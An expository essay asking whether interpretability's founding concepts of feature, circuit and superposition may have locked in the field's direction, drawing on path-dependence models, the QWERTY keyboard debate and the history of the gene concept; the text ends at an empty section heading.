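# How early conceptual frameworks shape and constrain interpretability research

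## The founding concepts of interpretability and the worry about them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Engineers know how to train these networks, but training produces an enormous table of numbers, none of which a person chose for a purpose. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain a network through its internal parts and computations. The name also refers to the community that grew around this aim after 2020. Much of its work relies on a few concepts, above all the feature, the circuit and superposition, which a small number of researchers set out between 2020 and 2022. These concepts have guided what people look for inside networks, which tools they build and what they accept as an explanation. They may also have narrowed the field before anyone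 knew whether the concepts were right.

### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron in an artificial network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final outputs are good.

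Suppose a layer has two neurons and receives the numbers 2 and 1. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, so its activation is 2 − 1 = 1. The second has weights 0.5 and 1, so its activation is 1 + 1 = 2. The two activations form the vector (1, 2), which is a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. A direction is an arrow on that graph. The layer's activation along the arrow (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The arrow (1, 0) is also a direction, and it picks out the first neuron. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

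### Three claims about networks

Most of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay from March 2020 in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are subgraphs of the network made up of some features and the weights between them. The third, which they named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

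Their evidence came mainly from a single image classifier, InceptionV1, and was very thorough for some of its neurons, such as the curve detectors, which activate strongly when an image contains a curve at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues generated images that maximised these activations and got curves. They looked at the photographs that produced the strongest activations, tested the neurons on synthetic curves, and rotated images to see the activation pass from one detector to the detector for the next angle. They worked out a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights and checked which later neurons used the output. Finally, they built a curve detector by setting weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

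"Zoom In" supported universality with two families of low-level detectors that recurred in a handful of vision networks, and it called this evidence "anecdotal". Many researchers at the time doubted that networks contained meaningful features at all, and a common view was that image classifiers pick up little more than texture. The paper's detailed examples all came from vision, whereas the field now works mostly on transformers, the architecture of language models.

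Olah and colleagues meant these claims both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as "normative claims about how it's useful to understand them". The distinction mattered later because a measurement can count against the claim that features are the fundamental unit, but it is much harder to refute the advice to study networks as though they were. That requires showing that other advice is more useful, which somebody would have to follow for a few years to find out.

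Olah and colleagues took a precedent from biology. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form freely out of a fluid, much as crystals do. Modern biology has kept the first two claims, but the third turned out, in their words, "horribly wrong". Robert Remak published observations of cell division in 1852, and three years later Rudolf Virchow made it a principle that every cell comes from another cell. Olah and colleagues concluded that it is worth stating a strong version of what one believes, even if it may prove wrong.

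Schwann held much the same view of conjecture. In *Microscopical Researches into the Accordance in the Structure and Growth of Animals and Plants*, he separated theory from observation with some care. He thought a provisional explanation was useful to science even when it was "in danger of being overthrown by subsequent observations", and he offered crystallisation only as a hypothesis that might guide new investigations. The three-claim summary that circulates in biology textbooks, whose original source Olah and colleagues could not find, omits this caution.

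The founders foresaw that part of their framework might fail, but the precedent they had in cell theory was a reassuring one. Schwann correctly identified the cell as the basic unit of life but was wrong about how cells form, and biologists could replace his third claim without changing the first. Olah and colleagues likewise judged that research on circuits could survive the failure of universality, though not of the other two claims. Because Schwann was right about the unit, cell theory doesn't show what happens when a field chooses the wrong one.

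### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A problem with using the neuron as the unit of analysis had already appeared in 2020. One neuron in InceptionV1 activates strongly for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it contain whiskers and shiny car bonnets, rather than any quality that cats and cars might share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which researchers cannot examine one at a time.

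Olah and colleagues traced a car detector through the weights of InceptionV1. A neuron in a middle layer activates strongly for wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

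The word has since come to stand for a general hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two neurons that allows negative activations could store three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Projecting them onto the three directions gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. It also makes neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron here takes part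 in all three features. Bereska and Gavves (2024) add in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large layer could in principle hold a vast number of features.

Adding up directions in this way assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions that add together. On this view, a layer's activations are roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers every concept, and a weak version, which covers only some. Together, the two hypotheses motivated the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are latents,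 though most people call them features. Results with sparse autoencoders have so far been mixed.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence and conclude that the field's core hypotheses have shaped both methods and experiments but are "not yet rigorously proven". They regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, with many counterexamples. They still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

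The meaning of "feature", the central term, has also changed. The glossary to *Zoom In* defines a feature as a function that computes a single number from the input, and in practice a direction. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and they repeat the comparison with cells. Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences its expression. A ring or a curved sheet can be a feature under this last definition but not under the first.

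### Kuhn's vocabulary

People who discuss whether a field has settled on the right concepts tend to borrow their terms from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn defined a paradigm as an achievement that a whole scientific community recognises and that gives it model problems and solutions for a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes this narrow sense, the exemplar, from a wider one that covers everything the community shares, including theories, values, instruments and metaphysics.

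Normal science is work within a paradigm. Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles, because researchers assume that a solution exists and that the accepted methods will find it. If they fail, the failure counts against them rather than the paradigm. An anomaly is a result that violates expectations based on the paradigm. Scientists mostly set anomalies aside or explain them away, and they lose confidence in the paradigm only when troublesome ones accumulate. Kuhn called this loss of confidence a crisis. Even then, scientists do not abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it. Before a field has its first paradigm, it consists of rival schools that each argue from first principles, as students of electricity did in the early eighteenth century until Benjamin Franklin's theory won most of them over.

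Kuhn valued this commitment because it made detailed work possible, and he thought patience with anomalies was often justified. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, was half the observed value. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but most kept working with it, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law.

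Researchers dispute where interpretability stands on this scale. Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's account of fields without a paradigm "eerily reminiscent" of their own field, where researchers did not agree on what to study or how to judge results. Bereska and Gavves still called the field "pre-paradigmatic" in 2024, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that this description is common.

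Lee Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field has had a paradigm from the start, because it took almost all of its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks. He describes two waves of research within this paradigm. The first documented interpretable neurons but also found polysemantic ones, an anomaly that neuroscientists had known as mixed selectivity since perhaps 1998. The second responded with superposition and sparse dictionaries, and he thinks it has been in crisis since 2025, partly because nobody can satisfactorily define a feature. Sharkey has a stake in this argument because his own team is developing a rival method, and he grants that his conclusion changes if the field is seen as a branch of machine learning instead.

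The historical half of his case is strong. Barez and colleagues likewise trace the idea of neurons that encode interpretable features back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work. But much of the dispute is about how much agreement a field needs before it has a paradigm. The weaker notion of a framework is enough for asking whether early concepts constrain later research. A framework is the set of concepts, methods and standards of success that a group of researchers takes for granted, and a group can have one while the wider field is still arguing.

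### The worry as an argument

One can set out the worry in three premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: Researchers chose interpretability's basic concepts early and on limited evidence.

The second premise is that tools, training and citation have since reinforced those concepts, and would have done so to some extent even if the concepts were wrong.

Premise 3: Reinforcement raises the cost of working with alternatives.

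Conclusion: The field may keep its founding concepts for reasons other than their truth.

The first premise is the easiest to accept because the founders supplied most of the evidence for it. It is also the least damaging, because every science begins with too little evidence.

Two recent papers show signs of the second premise. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to models of proteins rather than images, but its background section still presents features, circuits and universality as the field's three main ideas, citing the 2020 essay for two of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists assumptions that many researchers informally work with: activations encode features, layers combine features in circuits, and circuits implement algorithms that people can understand. Kuhn would have expected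 this, since he wrote that students accept theories on the authority of teacher and text. But true concepts also persist and spread to new applications by the same routes, so we can't use survival alone to distinguish between the two explanations.

Kuhn compared changing frameworks in science to retooling in manufacturing: "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it". A laboratory with working software, trained students and a published record in one framework gives up more by switching in its sixth year than in its first. Researchers who stay outside a dominant framework face a different problem, since their colleagues stop reading their work. If these pressures are strong enough, early and partly accidental choices can change where a field ends up, which is called path dependence.

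However, the field has already changed its unit of analysis once. By 2023 many researchers had turned from single neurons to directions because polysemantic neurons made single neurons a poor unit. They seem to have been responding to evidence. The change was also fairly easy, since the 2020 definition of a feature already allowed for directions and nobody had to give up the word. A harder test would be a case in which the evidence went against features or circuits themselves and researchers kept using them anyway, or one in which an equally promising alternative failed for lack of people and tools.

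## How an early lead can become permanent

Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have built simple models in which an early lead decides the outcome, even though everyone makes sensible choices. If research works this way, a promising approach could fail only because a rival started earlier, even when researchers compare results and most would rather use a method that works. The models are too simple to predict what a real field will do, but researchers can use them to identify the conditions the result depends on and then look for those conditions in a particular case.

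### Pólya's urn

In 1923 F. Eggenberger and George Pólya described an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. A second red draw would raise the chance of red to 3/4, while a black draw would leave two balls of each colour. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold three red and one black, two of each, or one red and three black. After three draws there are four possible mixtures, each with a probability of 1/4, and the pattern continues.

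In the long run, the share of red balls settles on a fixed value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). One run of the urn might settle near 0.83 and the next near 0.31, although nothing about the colours favours either result.

Early draws matter most because the urn is nearly empty. The first added ball moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Adding one ball to an urn with 500 of each colour moves the share by a twentieth of a percentage point. Half of all runs begin with three draws of the same colour, and that colour then has a 15 in 16 chance of ending up in the majority.

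The outcome depends heavily on the rule for drawing and adding balls. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour depends on the square of its share. A colour with 60% of the balls then gets 69% of the draws, and one colour eventually makes up almost the whole urn. According to Pemantle, this can happen even if the losing option has some advantage. But if every draw also adds a little of the opposite colour, the urn always drifts back towards an even split, even with 1,000 new balls of the drawn colour for each ball of the other.

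But the drift can be extremely slow. If each draw adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the average imbalance halves each time the number of draws grows about 32-fold. If the ratio is 1,000 to one, the number of draws has to grow by a factor with about 150 digits to halve the imbalance. A small flow of people into an unpopular option prevents permanent lock-in in theory, but it may not change anything within a researcher's lifetime.

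### Arthur's competing technologies

Neither colour in the urn is better than the other, so the model can't show how a preference gets overridden. The economist W. Brian Arthur added preferences, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in a much-cited article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users, who arrive one at a time in random order and choose permanently. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for instance because experience leads to better versions.

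Take a user who prefers B. Her base payoff is *a* from A and *b* from B, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds *s* to its payoff. If A has *n*<sub>A</sub> adopters and B has *n*<sub>B</sub>, she chooses A when

*a* + *s* × *n*<sub>A</sub> > *b* + *s* × *n*<sub>B</sub>

which is the same as

*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

With *a* = 8, *b* = 10 and *s* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 / 0.1 = 20. If A has 60 adopters and B has 40, both technologies give her 14 and she is indifferent. If A gains one more adopter, it gives her 14.1 and she chooses it, even though she would prefer B if the two were equally popular.

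From that point everyone chooses A, including those who would have preferred B, and each new user adds to the lead. This is lock-in, the stage of path dependence at which an option stays in place because users would lose too much by switching, even if a better one exists. If the users who prefer A have the mirror-image payoffs, they all choose B once it leads by more than 20. Between these limits, each new user is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one, until it reaches 21 in one direction or the other, which takes 441 users on average. The two technologies start with equal chances, but if A gets seven users ahead, its chance of winning rises to two thirds.

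Arthur emphasised that nobody could predict the winner from preferences and payoffs alone. The winner also depends on what he called historical small events, which are too fine for an observer's model to include, such as who happened to need a machine first. He also emphasised how rigid the outcome becomes. At a lead of 21, a user who prefers B would lose only 0.1 by choosing B, so a small subsidy would be enough to persuade her to choose it, but at a lead of 121 she would lose 10.1.

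A worse option can become locked in without luck. Suppose all users are alike. Option A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while option B starts at 8 and gains 0.2. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 users, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 28 if the same 100 people had chosen it. Each user chose the better option at the time, and anyone who knew the numbers could have predicted the result.

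An early lead becoming permanent depends on returns that keep increasing with adoption. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, and Arthur expected technologies of this kind to share a market. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of adoption level off. Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* credits Arthur with showing that whether markets choose the best technology, as economists usually hold, depends on how returns change with adoption.

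### Frameworks in place of technologies

Arthur's terms translate fairly directly into research.

| In Arthur's model | In a research field |
|---|---|
| Base payoff | How well a framework suits a researcher's question before anyone else uses it |
| Gain per adopter | What each further researcher adds: code that others can reuse, students who already know the methods, reviewers who can judge the work |
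| Lead | The difference in the number of researchers using each framework |
| Lock-in | Newcomers join the larger framework whatever their own question needs |

With the numbers above, a doctoral student whose question suits framework B would abandon B for A once A led by more than 20 researchers. If each researcher's code and training were only half as useful to others, the gain per adopter would be 0.05 and the lead would have to exceed 40. A field that shares its tools more may therefore reach lock-in sooner, even though sharing tools is good for research in most other ways.

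Understanding Society's *Path dependency in formation of academic disciplines* (2017) lists what holds a discipline together: a model of explanation, some key examples of good theories, and institutions that fund research, train young researchers and validate findings. Validation may be the hardest of these to do without, because a laboratory can't appoint its own reviewers, even if it can write its own software and train its own students.

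Arthur assumed that the competing technologies are open to everyone and that nobody can price or promote them strategically. This fits science better than industry, because nobody owns a scientific concept, while typewriter companies used both pricing and promotion. He also assumed that each adopter chooses one technology and keeps it, which fits research badly, since researchers can change methods in mid-career or use two at once. The returns to adopting a popular framework also level off, because a tenth tutorial adds little to the first nine, and a crowded topic leaves fewer new results for each person to find. For these reasons, it seems more likely that most researchers will use one framework while a minority elsewhere use others than that one framework will exclude the rest completely.

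Another difference is that the payoff in the model is whatever benefits the user. A researcher's payoff includes publications and jobs, which are related to a framework's truth but distinct from it.

There is a literature on path dependence in science, including Peacock's *Path Dependence in the Production of Scientific Knowledge* (2009). Economists have also applied the idea to their own field. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued Arthur's working paper, says the paper took six years and 14 rewrites because it challenged economic orthodoxy. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, the economic historian Paul David suggested that economists resisted historical explanations because they had already invested so much in another way of thinking. He may have been right, but people whose ideas meet resistance have a reason to like this explanation,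 and they can give it just as easily when their ideas are bad.

### When everyone sees the same results

Arthur's users know exactly what each option will give them, but scientists have to find out, partly from each other. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this situation in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), using computer simulations of a model that two economists had proposed. In the model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods. Each uses the method that currently seems better, observes how often it succeeds, and revises their opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

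A scientist who drops a method produces no more evidence about it, so a mistaken rejection can go uncorrected. Suppose an established method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one succeeds 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. The new method has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer in ten trials. If everybody sees such a run at once and finds it convincing, they all return to the established method, and nobody discovers that the run was bad luck. If only two colleagues see it, the others carry on testing the new method and may correct the mistake.

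Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, but the more reliable communities took longer to reach agreement. In a second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he argued that different approaches should survive long enough to keep people from discarding a theory too quickly, but not so long that they prevent agreement. Limited communication can achieve this, and so can stubborn scientists who start out with extreme opinions. When a community has both, disagreement lasts too long and the community does worse than with either alone.

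The single-person version of this problem is called the two-armed bandit, after a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different unknown rates. A gambler who always pulls the lever with the better record may settle permanently on the worse lever after a few unlucky pulls of the better one. Pemantle describes a remedy in which the gambler keeps pulling the other lever with a small, gradually shrinking probability. In the long run, the gambler's average winnings per pull then match the better lever's. This remedy is harder to apply in science because somebody has to spend several years on the approach that looks worse, and if it turns out to be better, most of the benefit goes to colleagues.

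Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that reducing communication helps only when learning is difficult, with few scientists, small experiments and two methods of nearly equal quality. Outside that range, communities that share everything are about as accurate and reach agreement faster. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that only robust results should guide advice to real communities, and that reducing communication is a "robustly poor recommendation".

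This objection weakens the advice much more than the mechanism. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many different arrangements help groups for the same reason: they keep several solutions alive while the group is still deciding. Some don't involve withholding results from anyone. But all of them can be overdone, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that they can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it.

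Young fields often seem to fall within the difficult range, because comparisons between whole frameworks are few, slow and noisy, though this is a matter of judgement. However, the scientists in Zollman's model all agree on what counts as a success, and researchers with different frameworks may not. The model also gives each method a fixed success rate, whereas a real method usually improves as people work on it. When a real method is neglected, people therefore gather less evidence about it and do less to improve it.

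### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's telling, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 so that the typing bars came up from different directions and jammed less often. A sewing-machine factory owned by Remington produced about 1,000 of the typewriters. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. The Dvorak keyboard, which appeared in 1932 and was reportedly 35% faster, never displaced it.

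*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the story famous and gave three reasons for the lock-in. Keyboards and typists' skills are useful only together. The cost of using a layout falls as more people share it. Typists can't easily unlearn a layout, even though manufacturers could change the keys quite cheaply.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the claim that the market had chosen badly. They reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Later researchers have not agreed on the question. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets in 2009 and never saw participants get stuck with the worse product. They concluded, in a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), that the danger of getting stuck lies "more in the minds of theorists" than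 in real markets. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) used probability theory to test several supposed myths about the keyboard and found strong support for David's arguments. But in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) wrote that David's article had itself entrenched two important misconceptions in many people's minds.

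Much of the disagreement is about how much the word "lock-in" should imply. It is hard to dispute that the QWERTY layout persisted or that retraining typists is costly, so QWERTY is a good example of reinforcement. But it is a weak example of harm, because the evidence that its persistence left anyone worse off is poor.

Liebowitz and Margolis made the distinction more precise in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) by separating three degrees of path dependence. In the first, the starting point affects the outcome but nobody loses by it, as with the side of the road on which a country drives. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew, and by then it is expensive to change. Arthur's example of the narrow gauge of British railways, which engineers chose for sound reasons at the time, probably belongs here. In the third, people stay with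 an inferior option although they know, or could easily find out, that a better one is available and worth the cost of changing. Only the third involves an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare.

Some arithmetic helps distinguish the second and third degrees. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a user will stay with the old technology unless the discounted value of the future gains exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose changing frameworks would lose a laboratory one year of output, and the laboratory discounts future output at 5% a year. A permanent gain of 4% is then worth 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 years of output, so the laboratory should keep its framework. A permanent gain of 10% is worth two years, so it should switch.

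But suppose the 10% gain appears only if most other laboratories move too, because moving alone means losing the shared tools and sympathetic reviewers. Each laboratory then waits for the others, and all are worse off than if they had moved together. A company that owns a better product can profit by solving this problem, for example by selling cheaply until enough people have switched. Nobody can do this with a scientific concept, although funders can support early converts and researchers can win a reputation by reviving a neglected idea. Third-degree cases may therefore be more common in science than Liebowitz and Margolis believe they are in markets. This argument rests only on incentives, and nobody seems to have counted the cases.

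### Four tests for a historical case

The models and the keyboard dispute suggest four questions to ask about any framework that may have lasted longer than its merits justify, including those built on the gene or the feature.

*Was the early choice contingent?* A choice is contingent if it could easily have gone differently given what people knew at the time. This is more likely if the concept had serious rivals and took the lead for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its supporters having the first laboratory or textbook. If several groups arrived at the same concept independently, the choice was probably not contingent.

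Showing that an early choice of framework reinforced itself requires evidence that people adopted the framework because others already had, for instance that newcomers followed the available tools and training even where the results were weak. The framework's survival alone is not enough. Sydow and colleagues (2009), who study path dependence in organisations, also treat self-reinforcing mechanisms as central in their three-stage account, which ends in lock-in.

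One test of lock-in is whether switching was hard, counting both the time it takes to learn something new and what a researcher loses by moving alone. If people switched quickly once better evidence arrived, there was no lock-in, however strong the early lead had been.

Whether a better option was available is usually the hardest question to answer, because the losing option was never developed as far. In Arthur's example of steam cars, petrol engines gained their decisive lead in North America between about 1896 and 1898, when one or two models were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that engineers could design a steam system that weighed about the same as an ordinary car's engine, with fuel costs no higher. This suggests that steam might have competed, but a design study can't show what seventy years of actual development would have produced.

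A case can pass some of these tests and fail others. The clock that Paolo Uccello painted for Florence cathedral in 1443 runs anticlockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550. The choice of clockwise was presumably contingent and would now be very hard to reverse, but nobody is worse off because of it. In the example of the identical users who all chose A, there was no accident, yet the outcome was worse than it could have been.

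Historical cases are also a biased sample. People tend to write about frameworks that misled a field, because a long-lived mistake makes a better story than a concept that worked. Suppose 100 fields each adopt an early framework, and 10 of the frameworks prove seriously misleading. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and only 4 of the other 90, two thirds of the published cases will be misleading frameworks, although the true rate is one in ten. Anyone who estimated the risk from those cases would overstate it almost sevenfold.

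There is a smaller bias in the other direction. Historians can identify a misleading framework only after a field has found something better, so mistakes nobody has noticed yet are missing from the record, and it is hard to say how many there are. A collection of well-chosen cases is much better evidence of how a framework becomes entrenched than of how often this happens.

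## Genetics: how naming a unit directs research

Biologists have organised the study of heredity around the gene for more than a century, although they have revised their idea of what a gene is several times. The concept helped researchers locate hereditary differences on chromosomes decades before they knew what genes were made of. It also encouraged the belief that single genes build single traits, which its most forceful critic disputed in a book left unfinished at his death.

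### From a placeholder to a place on a chromosome

In the 1860s Gregor Mendel crossed yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded ones. All the offspring had yellow seeds, but about a quarter of the next generation had green seeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, Mendel was studying hybrids and did not claim to have found laws of heredity. Other biologists made that claim after 1900, when several botanists independently got similar results and drew attention to his paper. William Bateson's group at Cambridge explained the ratio with hereditary factors. Each plant has two copies of a factor for seed colour and passes on one at random. A single yellow copy makes the seeds yellow, so only the quarter of plants that receive two green copies have green seeds.

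In 1909 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" for such a factor. He wanted a term free of existing theories about hereditary particles, and he meant only that "something" in the egg or sperm helps to determine a property of the organism. Because the term assumed so little, a researcher could treat white eyes in a fly as the marker of a hereditary difference and follow it through the generations without knowing how eyes get their colour.

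Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students at Columbia University located genes on chromosomes, the thread-like bodies in the cell nucleus. From 1910 they studied mutations in fruit flies and found that flies usually, but not always, inherited certain mutations together. They concluded that these genes lie in a line on the same chromosome. When an egg forms, paired chromosomes can exchange segments, which separates genes that had been together. The farther apart two genes are, the more often an exchange occurs between them.

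Suppose a female fly carries mutations *a* and *b* on one chromosome and neither on its partner. She mates with a male that has only the mutant versions, so the offspring show whatever they inherited from her. Of 1,000 offspring, 475 have both mutations, 475 have neither, 25 have only *a* and 25 have only *b*. The 50 with a single mutation come from eggs in which an exchange separated the two genes. They make up 5% of the offspring, so the genes are 5 map units apart. If *b* and a third gene, *c*, separate in 10% of eggs, and *a* and *c* in 14%, the order must be *a*, *b*, *c*, because *a* and *c* separate most often. The distance from *a* to *c* is 14 units rather than 5 + 10 = 15 because 0.5% of eggs have an exchange in both gaps, which puts *a* and *c* back together. Those eggs count towards both of the shorter distances but not towards the long one.

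Radick (2020) points out in *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, drawing on the historian Robert Kohler, that wild fruit flies vary too much to show Mendel's ratios, so Morgan's group had to breed out the variation before the method would work. By the 1930s microscopists could match the maps to visible landmarks on chromosomes, so the maps were right, but they described flies that researchers had made simple enough to map.

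### Enzymes, codes and programs

Geneticists next asked what a gene does chemically. George Beadle and Edward Tatum worked with a bread mould that can live on a simple diet because it makes most of the substances it needs. They looked for mutants that grew only on a richer diet and worked out which nutrient each one could no longer make. A mutant that needs a particular vitamin has probably lost one chemical step in making it, and each step uses a specific enzyme. These results supported the "one gene, one enzyme" hypothesis, which gave the gene a chemical function in addition to its position on a chromosome.

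The language of information arrived at about the same time. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote of a hereditary "code-script" in 1944, and in 1958 Francis Crick proposed that the order of the bases in DNA is a code for the order of the amino acids in a protein. The metaphor led researchers to a very good question, which was how bases specify amino acids, but it also suggested a poor method for answering it. Several theorists treated the question as a problem in cryptography and failed to solve it with mathematics and computers. Laboratory experiments began to answer it in 1961, when Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added artificial RNA containing only the base uracil to a cell extract and obtained a protein containing only the amino acid phenylalanine. Three uracils in a row therefore stand for phenylalanine, and by 1967 laboratories had worked out the rest of the code in similar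 ways.

In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod showed that some bacterial genes control others, and biologists began to speak of a genetic program. The term implies that the DNA contains the instructions and the rest of the cell is the machine that carries them out. Jacob and Monod's own example fits this picture only partly, because a bacterium's genes for digesting lactose stay off until lactose arrives from outside. What the genes do therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the DNA.

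### The unit comes apart

Classical geneticists had pictured genes as beads on a string. Each gene had one function, a mutation changed the whole gene, and exchanges between chromosomes happened only between genes. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer tested this picture with viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses multiply so quickly that he could detect very rare exchanges. He found that exchanges also happen inside a gene and that mutations can occur at many points within it.

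Benzer therefore proposed replacing "gene" with "cistron" for the unit of function, "recon" for the unit of recombination and "muton" for the unit of mutation. In modern terms, a mutation can alter a single base and recombination can occur between neighbouring bases, whereas a cistron usually contains hundreds or thousands of bases. Only "cistron" came into some use, and most biologists kept saying "gene".

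The next discovery undermined the idea of the gene as a single unit of function. In 1977 researchers studying a virus found that a single messenger RNA, the working copy from which a cell makes a protein, matched several separate stretches of DNA. The cell copies the whole region, cuts out some parts and joins the rest. Walter Gilbert named the discarded parts introns and the others exons. Most genes in animals and plants have this structure, and cells can often join the exons in more than one way. If a gene has four exons and the middle two are optional, it can produce four different messenger RNAs, so it does not correspond to a single protein.

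The number of genes a person has therefore depends on how "gene" is defined. The human genome contains roughly 23,000 protein-coding genes if a gene is a region of DNA. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller wrote in *The century of the gene* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2002) that estimates at the time put the number more than ten times as high if a gene is the messenger RNA used to make a protein.

### Difference-makers and trait-makers

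The phrase "a gene for red flowers" can mean that the gene makes flowers red, or that a difference in this gene explains why one plant has red flowers and another has white ones. The second claim is much weaker. Similarly, a blown fuse explains why one of two otherwise identical houses is dark, even though fuses don't produce light.

Morgan and three of his students explained this in their 1915 textbook. At about 20°C, the red primrose has red flowers and the white primrose has white ones, but at 30°C both have white flowers. The red primrose therefore inherits a way of responding to temperature, and the genetic difference between the two plants produces a difference in colour only when it is cool enough. They also reported that 25 places on the chromosomes were already known to affect eye colour in flies. They thought one could still call a mutation the cause of pink eyes, as long as one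 meant that the mutation was the one difference between two flies.

Many biologists have since defended "gene for" as shorthand for this careful meaning. Richard Dawkins argued in 1982 that anyone who accepts a gene for tallness in peas should also accept a gene for reading in humans, because both phrases refer only to a genetic contribution to variation. Radick replies that abbreviations normally come after what they abbreviate, whereas here the cruder meaning came first. Critics of Bateson's school, including Morgan at the time, were the ones who insisted that a factor's effects depend on its context. Radick thinks the cruder meaning survives because genetics courses begin with Mendel's peas, where it works perfectly. Students learn to treat other traits like those of the peas, and then learn the complications as exceptions.

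Dawkins is right about what the phrase logically means, but Radick's claim is about how people use it. A geneticist can define the phrase correctly in an exam and still expect one gene per trait when reading about a new disease.

### Weldon's alternative

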